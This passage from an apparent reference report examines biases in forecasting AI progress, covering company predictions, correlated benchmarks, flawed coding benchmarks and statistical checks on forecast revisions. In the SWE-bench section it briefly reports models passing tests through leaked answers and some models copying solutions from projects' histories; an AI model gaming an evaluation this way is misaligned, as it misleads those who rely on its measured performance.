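Compute may affect algorithms in another way, because some improvements help much only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in a large one. A developer with less training compute than expected would gain less from such a technique. Davidson thinks the effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress,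 but calls on them to publish the data that would settle the question.

To slow AI down, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of compute that companies use to make models more capable at 15%, starting in January 2027. It roughly estimates that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In its illustration, a company starts by using 64% of its compute this way, so the cap would be more than a fourfold cut. By Greenblatt's formula, that would roughly halve the rate of software progress. By comparison, overstating research compute by a factor of 1.38 overstates the rate by about 16%.

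## Which of the biases also distort forecasts of AI capabilities

The habits that cause errors in power and spending forecasts could distort any AI forecast, including one based only on test scores. The table shows whether each cause of those errors also distorts forecasts of AI capabilities.

| Cause | Closest counterpart in AI forecasting | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring and expected fade | Extending an old growth rate, or expecting progress to level off | In part |
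| Speculative requests | Dated predictions by AI companies | In part |
| Double counting | Many correlated tests, or one trend used twice | Yes |
| Incentives | Companies that gain from seeming fast or seeming safe | In part |
| Unequal costs of error | Preparing for an early date | Yes, but it isn't a bias |
| Changing definitions | Tests that are flawed, replaced or rescaled | Yes, more severely |
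| Construction limits | Shortages of compute and of people to check AI's work | In part |

### Expecting progress to slow

The leading AI companies' revenue multiplied by 3.2 in 2024, according to Todd, and respondents to AI Digest's survey predicted roughly the same growth for 2025. But growth sped up, and by early 2026 revenue was growing eightfold a year. Unlike a benchmark, revenue has no maximum score, so a flawed test can't explain the error.

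METR's first trend in time horizons also proved too slow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, notes that a Claude model from early 2025 could complete tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and that a model released a year later could complete 12-hour tasks. If time horizons had doubled every seven months, as in METR's first trend, the later model would have managed tasks of only about five hours.

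Some forecasters noticed the faster pace but expected it to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its author expected reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to take up a sizeable share of developers' compute by then, presumably leaving less room to increase that share. That is a better reason than capital-spending analysts had for forecasting 20% growth two years running. Even so, METR found in November 2026 that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

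Caution about test scores is easier to defend, because scores can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, of roughly this form:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a sets how steeply scores rise. With a = 1, a model whose capability starts equal to the test's difficulty and rises one unit at a time scores 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. These equal steps in capability add 23 points, then 15, then 7. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted similar curves to record scores and estimated that scores level off at 94% on MMLU and 92% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

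The highest achievable score on a test can be much lower than 100%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, often because the tests rejected correct solutions. If those 82 problems were impossible to solve, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The slowdown was therefore weak evidence that models had stopped improving. The survey's forecast of 88% for the end of 2025 was above that maximum.

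Anchoring also partly affects forecasts of AI capabilities. Forecasters are right to expect smaller gains on a test when scores are near the maximum, but they need a separate reason to expect AI itself to improve more slowly. Anthropic accepts that its trends may turn out to be S-curves, though it reports no sign of flattening so far.

### Company predictions that have come due

An executive risks little by announcing a date for an AI milestone, much as a developer does by requesting power for a project that may never go ahead. The target dates of two well-known predictions have now passed.

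In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found six months later that the 90% prediction had not come true across the industry. If the prediction is read more generously as covering only Anthropic's own code, whether it came true depends on what counts as code.

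| Date | Share written by AI | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged code, outside estimate |
| About January 2026 | 70–90% | Code written with Claude Code's assistance |
| January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | All code, according to an executive |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude |

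Merged code is code that a company has accepted into its shared codebase. The outside estimate comes from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, and the 70–90% figure comes from Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*. The executive is Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and was quoted by Fortune (2026). The first and last rows come from Anthropic's June article.

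Measured by merged code, the prediction missed its September 2025 deadline by a wide margin. By May 2026, 14 months after Amodei made it, Claude's measured share was still only "over 80%". Anthropic calls that figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work, so the true share may have reached 90% by then. If so, the prediction took two to three times as long as Amodei expected. In autumn 2025, Amodei called it "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said it held on many teams but not uniformly. Nobody can score the second half of the prediction, because Amodei said only that it "may" happen.

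OpenAI's prediction is harder to judge. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company had met the goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

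OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of their own, and that the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices. It also reported that agents' success rates had generally risen since January, but that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

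The usage figures show that researchers find agents useful, not that agents work as well as an intern. OpenAI's definition allows human direction, so the interventions don't conflict with it. But six months earlier, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* had described the goal as a system that runs experiments autonomously and makes small discoveries, and OpenAI's evidence doesn't show that it met that version. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result. The fairest conclusion is that OpenAI met the goal on time by its own definition, but outsiders can't confirm it.

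The comparison with speculative requests is only partly valid. ERCOT had to add every request to its total, while AI forecasters rarely add up company predictions. Many speculative data centres will also never be built, whereas the predictions by company leaders that Todd checked mostly came true, but late.

Some larger predictions haven't come due yet, including Anthropic's "powerful AI" by early 2027 and OpenAI's automated AI researcher by March 2028. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a chance of more than 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. A probability is easier to score than a claim that something "may" happen, but only alongside other predictions, because a single outcome can't show that 60% was wrong.

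### One advance counted many times

A new model often sets records on a dozen tests at once. A forecaster who moves a milestone earlier for each record counts the same progress repeatedly, as the four utilities did when they each included the same data centre in their forecasts.

Researchers have measured how closely benchmark scores move together. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Krakauer, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) estimated how much of the variation in scores a single underlying factor can explain. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* did the same with a broader and less complete set of results.

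| Measurement | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, rankings | At least 15 benchmarks | Median correlation 0.73 |
| Zhu, rankings | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | Mean correlation 0.79 |
| Zhu, single factor | Same data | 79% of variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% of variation |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% of variation |
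| Epoch AI, single factor | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half of variation |

Epoch AI found that model rankings on benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlate nearly as strongly (0.68) as rankings on benchmarks from the same category (0.79). A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank models identically, and 0 that the rankings are unrelated.

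If n benchmarks all have correlation r with each other, their average is only as informative as this many independent benchmarks:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.79, Zhu's 12 benchmarks are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, so records on all 12 are little more evidence of progress than a record on one. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. For pairs of recent AI systems, scores on other benchmarks were enough to predict which system would do better on a given benchmark 83% of the time.

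Benchmarks agree partly because newer models beat older ones on almost all of them. Zhu found that release date explains about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, so even models released at the same time tend to be strong or weak across benchmarks.

Krakauer's results are the best reason to doubt that the overlap will last. On four benchmarks, the single factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% after reasoning models arrived. The first figure comes from only eight models and the second from four. Zhu's larger sample from July 2026 gave 79%, though on different benchmarks.

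Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores move together. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs all tasks, so one advance raises every score. In a "contingent" world, developers pay to improve each ability separately, and the scores rise together because customers want all of them. Epoch AI sees some evidence for the contingent view in a smaller factor it calls "Claudiness", since Anthropic's models are better at acting as agents, and worse at images and mathematics, than their overall scores suggest. If the contingent view is right, a fall in AI spending would slow progress on many benchmarks at once.

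Forecasters can also count one trend twice. Suppose time horizons double every four months and a milestone needs six more doublings, which puts it 24 months away. A forecaster shortens this to 18 months because developers' compute is growing fourfold a year. But compute was already growing while METR measured the trend, so the 24-month estimate includes the effect of that growth. Compute growth would justify moving the date only if its rate changed. The same applies to AI's help with research.

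Agreement between methods can hide this kind of overlap. Todd points out that more revenue gives companies more money for compute, so revenue, compute and capabilities rise together. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, warns that two popular measures, METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index, may both have shown an acceleration in 2024 because they share a measurement flaw. Double counting therefore also affects forecasts of AI capabilities, and AI forecasters have no list of projects to check for duplicates.

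### Companies that gain from seeming fast, or safe

AI companies raise money more easily if investors expect fast progress. In June, while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, Anthropic published evidence that AI was speeding up its own development (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Redwood Research argues that Anthropic has an incentive to exaggerate progress and to present its predictions as basically right.

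AI companies' incentives don't always favor the same kind of estimate. The June article also argued that the world should have the option to pause frontier AI development. Kahn (2026), *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a slowdown just as the company announced its research intern. A company that wants to show its models are safe gains from a low estimate of how much AI speeds up research. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that covers this speedup and concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence and that the argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration. METR did not attribute these problems to incentives.

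The bias from incentives therefore carries over in part to forecasts of AI capabilities. An electric utility that owns power plants reliably gains from a high forecast, but whether an AI company gains from one depends on the audience. Nobody has measured how much incentives change the companies' forecasts.

The bias that arises when one kind of error does more harm than another applies fully to forecasts of AI capabilities. A Redwood Research author said in October 2025 that AI would probably not fully automate research engineering at the leading company until about the start of 2032, but thought it plausible before 2029 and believed society was dramatically underprepared. These views are consistent. If each month of being unprepared does four times as much harm as each month of preparing too early, a safety planner should be ready by the date by which full automation has a 20% chance of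 happening. That date could easily be years before the median.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems and keep 500. By February 2026 it had stopped reporting scores on the test. It found that some problems had flawed tests and that every leading model it checked had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included information about a later version of the software. Flawed tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so a forecaster can't tell whether a score is too high or too low.

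Benchmark scores also depend on how testers run the model. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch upgraded its testing software and raised its token limits in February 2026, and scores improved significantly when it retested key models. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A forecaster comparing a January score with a March one would have seen progress that came partly from the new setup.

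OpenAI recommended switching to the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At that pace, models would have reached 100% in under three more months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Solving every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, so some of the passes probably came from lenient tests, lucky guesses about hidden requirements or leaked answers. The research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

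Changing definitions distort forecasts of AI capabilities more than forecasts of spending. When Microsoft changed its treatment of leases, a reader could add back about $15 billion and compare the old and new figures. To make a similar comparison when a test changes, an AI forecaster has to run old models on the new test, which METR and Epoch AI sometimes do. If developers stop using a test, it may be impossible to check a forecast of its year-end score.

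### What makes AI different from a power grid

Utilities can measure electricity demand in gigawatts, but Lewis argues that AI capability has no comparable fixed unit. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much. If time horizons measured capability on an even scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined. GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's index rose from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch AI changed the scale. A claim that a forecast missed half of all progress therefore depends on the scale used. Forecasts of dates, such as when a model will first pass a given test, avoid much of this problem.

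Construction limits a grid for years at a time, while a better algorithm can raise AI capabilities within months. The closest counterpart is work that AI can't speed up, such as people checking its output. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the other 20% at the same speed as before, research moves 3.6 times as fast. Even with faster AI, it could never move more than five times as fast. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. Its engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

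Safety rules can also act as a limit. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model, and the compute used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. A forecast of Astra's release date would have been wrong, but a forecast of OpenAI's total compute use would hardly have changed.

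Energy demand and AI capabilities differ most in their feedback. High forecasts in Texas and PJM provoked opposition that may keep some data centres from connecting, whereas better AI models help researchers build the next ones. In one small test, Anthropic asks each new model to make a training program run faster, and the average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. If this kind of help keeps progress accelerating, forecasts that extend a past growth rate will repeatedly be too low. However, OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its own usage figures suggest, and its researchers also had much more compute in 2026.

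### Extrapolations run low and lists of plans run high

These cases suggest that in a boom, forecasts that extrapolate tend to be too low and forecasts that add up plans tend to be too high. That pattern is this reference's interpretation, not a finding from any of the sources. The table tests it on forecasts whose dates have arrived.

| Forecast | Basis | Result | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' capex, 2024 and 2025 | Growth assumed close to past rates | Spending 30% and 44% higher | Yes |
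| AI companies' revenue, 2025 | Growth close to the previous year's | About half the outcome | Yes |
| Time horizon, early 2026 | Seven-month doubling | 5 hours against 12 | Yes |
| Texas peak, summer 2026 | Customers' requests | 21 GW too high | Yes |
| AI writing 90% of Anthropic's code | Company prediction | At least several months late | Yes |
| US data-centre capacity, end of 2025 | List of projects | Capacity 16% higher | No |
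| PJM large loads, summer 2025 | Utilities' project lists | Too low in some areas, too high in others | Partly |
| Microsoft's capex, third quarter of 2025 | Company guidance | Spending 16% higher | No |

Plans are too high mainly when they are cheap to announce and the forecaster counts them almost in full, which explains the exceptions. Microsoft can lose more by missing its guidance than a developer loses by abandoning a connection request, and BloombergNEF and PJM's utilities discount projects before counting them. A list of plans can even be too low for distant years, because it leaves out projects that nobody has announced yet.

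Extrapolations can also be too high. The eight-hour time horizon that Greenblatt thought plausible by August 2025 came about six months late, and Andrae and Edler's projection from internet traffic far overstated data centres' electricity use. The thesis applies best to forecasters who extend a long-run growth rate of the quantity they are forecasting.

The evidence for AI capabilities alone is thinner, though Todd's comparison shows the same pattern. Outsiders, who mostly have past results to go on, made forecasts that were too low, while company leaders, who know their own plans, predicted progress too early. Most of the cases also come from one boom, and nobody selected them in advance. If AI spending fell sharply, forecasters who extended the boom's growth rate would be too high, as Nortel was in 2001.

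## Checks AI forecasters can apply to their own revisions

AI forecasters don't have to wait until 2030 to look for bias in their forecasts for that year. The table lists six checks.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every vintage | Moving windows and changed definitions that look like revisions | Bias in the forecasts themselves | Dated forecasts with the exact question |
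| Compare movement with uncertainty | Over-reaction and under-reaction | A wrong starting probability | Probabilities for about 20 or more questions |
| Track the size and frequency of revisions | Neglected forecasts and wild swings | Under-reaction when a trend breaks | A log of every review, including those that changed nothing |
| Apply a completion rate | Announcements taken at face value | Progress that nobody announced | All dated predictions, including failures |
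| Compare independent methods | Mistakes in one method's inputs | Mistakes that all the methods share | Each method's inputs and assumptions |
| Publish the planning date separately | Caution that readers mistake for bias | Bias in the central forecast | A full range of probabilities |

### Keep every vintage

A forecaster should save each forecast with its date, the exact question and the version of any benchmark it depends on. Fixed-target and rolling forecasts need separate records. Someone who said in 2024, 2025 and 2026 that human-level AI was "five years away" gave the same answer three times but moved the date from 2029 to 2031.

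Forecasters should also score short-range and long-range forecasts separately. The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Forecasters who average all their scores together can seem to improve just by making more short-range forecasts, which are easier. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on jobs, recommends scoring forecasts at several horizons and checking how they perform after sharp changes.

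*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the first question that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeated, in spring 2026. Panelists forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average forecast rose by 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Because the institute compared the same people, a change in the panel's membership can't explain the rise.

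The survey also shows why each answer needs its own date. When it opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon of any model at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The survey asked what the longest would be by the end of 2026, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. An answer of 3.4 hours implied a large gain in April but almost none after METR's result, so the median may mix forecasts based on different information.

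The exact wording matters because summaries can be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report *Introducing LEAP* after readers found an error involving a question that asked panellists to predict the panel's own later view.

### Compare movement with uncertainty

Nordhaus's test checks whether one revision predicts the next. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test for probabilities. They measure the uncertainty in a probability p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster,

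expected sum of squared changes = expected fall in p(1 − p)

They call the left side "movement". Suppose a forecaster's probability that AI will pass some test by a deadline rises from 0.2 to 0.4, then to 0.7, and finally to 1.0 when a model passes. The squared changes add up to a movement of 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.22. Uncertainty falls from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to zero, so the forecaster moved 0.06 more than expected.

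One path of revisions does not prove that a forecaster is irrational, because a rational forecaster could easily have produced it. The table shows all the ways the question could have turned out if, at each step, either the forecast rose or news settled the answer as no.

| Path | Chance | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0 | 50% | 0.04 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0 | 21.4% | 0.20 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0 | 8.6% | 0.62 |
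| 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 | 20% | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.16 |

No single path has a movement of exactly 0.16, but the average does. The test therefore needs many questions.

For one revision from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational forecaster expects q to equal p on average, so this difference averages zero. It is positive whenever a revision moves towards 50%. Too much movement suggests that forecasters over-react to news or forget older evidence, and too little suggests that they under-react or stick to their first view. The test can't detect errors in revisions that start from exactly 50%.

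This check also works before anyone knows the outcome, because the equation holds between any two dates. A forecaster who goes from 30% to 50% and back to 30% has a movement of 0.08 and no fall in uncertainty. If that happens on question after question, the forecaster is over-reacting.

In the 2019 draft of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only when total movement is at least 3. Questions that start at 20% contribute 0.16 each on average, so a forecaster needs about 19 of them to reach 3. Even then, the test often misses moderate bias. In simulations of people who gave new evidence 15% too little weight, it detected the bias 13% of the time with 10 questions and 63% with 100.

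They applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified, and people whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second. Forecasts from an algorithm that predicts baseball games moved about 7% too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, or 1% once the researchers removed very small trades.

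Random noise can make forecasters appear to overreact. If each published probability is randomly off by about 5 points, every revision adds 0.005 of false movement on average. Ten revisions add 0.05, nearly a third of the 0.16 of movement expected for a question that starts at 20%. Small survey panels are especially likely to have this problem.

The test works for successive forecasts of a dollar amount or a date only if the forecaster also publishes how uncertain each one is. AI forecasters can avoid this requirement by giving the probability that a milestone is reached by a fixed deadline, such as the end of 2028, instead of a median date.

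Nobody appears to have published this test on a large set of forecasts about AI progress. Researchers have applied it to AI models' own beliefs, which matters to forecasters who ask models for probabilities. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose laboratory experiments and found that all five over-reacted to new data, even after a correction for noise. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses a related test that regresses belief changes on prior beliefs. It found the opposite fault in tasks such as forecasting real events, where models drifted back towards their initial views as they reasoned.

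The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied a rule to estimates of AI risk that works even for a forecaster with only one question. Under this rule, a forecaster should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability will double. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability, but sees a 70% chance that they will put it at 20% next year, should already be at 14% or more.

### Revise often, and prepare for trend breaks

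Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who forecast geopolitical events in a tournament from 2011 to 2015. They measured how people revised their forecasts on half of the questions and how accurate they were on the other half. Forecasters who made frequent, small revisions had an average Brier score of 0.29, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is worst, while those who made rare, large revisions scored 0.43.

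When the researchers recalculated the forecasts with every revision up to 30% smaller, the final forecasts got up to 4% worse, so telling forecasters to make smaller revisions would not have helped. Small revisions were mainly a sign that the first forecast had been good. Frequent revisers started no better than anyone else but improved over time, and people who often re-entered the same number were less accurate. AI forecasters can apply this by looking for new evidence often.

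Atanasov and colleagues also found that slightly larger revisions would have improved the final forecasts, although the forecasters moved too much by Augenblick and Rabin's test. Both findings can be true because the test counts any move towards 50% as excess movement. Someone who starts at 90% when the evidence supports 50%, then moves to 70%, has corrected too little but still shows excess movement.

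Augenblick and Rabin's equation also shows how often small revisions should happen. A forecaster who starts at 10% and always moves by one point needs 900 revisions on average to reach 0% or 100%, because the squared revisions should add up to 0.09 on average and each one adds 0.0001. The forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* makes a similar case about AI risk. A commenter objected that real events don't unfold as a random walk. That is a good reason to expect some large jumps, which the equation allows because it fixes only the average total, not the size of each revision.

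Small revisions are a poor sign of accuracy when a trend breaks. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common, as in clinical trials. On questions where the status quo changed or timing didn't matter, the link between small revisions and accuracy was a third as strong as on other questions, and not statistically significant. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets.

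Forecasters can prepare by deciding in advance how far a surprising result would move them. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that time horizons are growing about threefold a year and a 20% chance that they are growing eightfold. The forecaster also judges that measured growth of 6- to 10-fold next year would have a 5% chance under the slow trend and a 50% chance under the fast one. If that happens, the probability of the fast trend should jump from 20% to 71%:

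(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.71

### Discount announcements by a completion rate

ERCOT measured how many data centres due by a given date had started, and used that share to discount new requests. Forecasters could discount AI companies' predictions in a similar way:

completion rate = predictions that came true by their deadline ÷ all predictions whose deadline has passed

Existing scorecards are too small or too selective to supply this rate. In September, AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades the "loudest" predictions about AI, listed one success among five settled predictions. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 72%, and loud predictions are probably bolder than most.

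Graders also need a rule for scoring partial hits. The annual State of AI Report (2026), which grades its own forecasts, counted 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses for 2018 to 2024. That is a 53% hit rate if partial hits count for nothing and 59% if they count as half. Its forecasts from 2025 had 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses, which is 20% under the first rule and 45% under the second.

Timing can also bias the rate, because a prediction can come true before its deadline but can't fail until the deadline passes. If companies make ten predictions for the end of 2027 and three come true by June, a scorecard of settled predictions will show 100% success, even if the other seven later fail. Graders should wait for the deadline before counting any of them.

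A useful record would include every dated prediction that a fixed list of companies makes in official posts, filings and executives' interviews. On the day they record each prediction, outsiders would write down how they will judge it, and two people would grade it separately. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is a partial model, scoring 16 companies on a common set of indicators, from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. Those scores can't be used to discount predictions about capabilities, because companies have much more control over whether they keep promises about their own conduct than over whether those predictions come true.

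The record should also include delays. A reader of *2025 in AI predictions* suggested a similar measure, the share of each person's errors that were too fast or too slow. The events that Todd checked typically took one to three times as long as company leaders had expected. If that ratio held for OpenAI's October 2025 goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, the goal would be met between March 2028 and January 2033, though a ratio from six-month predictions may not hold for longer ones. Forecasters should keep unfulfilled predictions in the record as "at least this late", because leaving them out would make delays look shorter than they are.

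Forecasters will need to recalculate the rate they use to discount companies' predictions when the companies' incentives change. If companies put more of their predictions in securities filings, where misleading investors can lead to lawsuits, those predictions will probably be more cautious, and forecasters who keep the old rate will discount them too much.

### Compare methods that can fail separately

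Before treating agreement between methods as evidence, a forecaster should list each method's inputs and look for overlaps. The AI Futures Project's three methods nearly agreed in August 2026, shortly before the group revised its forecast sharply. Asking several AI models for a forecast doesn't solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made correlated errors on 568 resolved Metaculus questions.

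When two methods disagree, the forecaster should first check whether they measure the same thing. Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmark-based time horizons and OpenAI's internal figure, which is about five doublings, or 21 months of progress if horizons double every 129 days. A forecaster who used the benchmark horizon to predict workplace automation would be about 21 months too early, even with the right growth rate. The difference in tasks may explain that gap but not the slower growth of OpenAI's internal horizon. The forecaster should investigate the slower growth, for example by checking whether it persists in OpenAI's next report.

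### Publish the planning date and the central forecast

A safety planner who prepares for the date by which AI has a 20% chance of reaching a milestone should also publish the central forecast, so that readers can check that forecast for bias.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's spring survey gives enough detail to calculate both dates. It asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be by the end of 2039, 50% by the end of 2050 and 75% by the end of 2065.

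Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The planning date is therefore 2039, and the central date, when the overall chance reaches 50%, is about 2057. Both dates are approximate because they combine medians that may come from different people. The survey's headline date of 2050 is earlier than the central date because it applies only if the milestone arrives before 2100.
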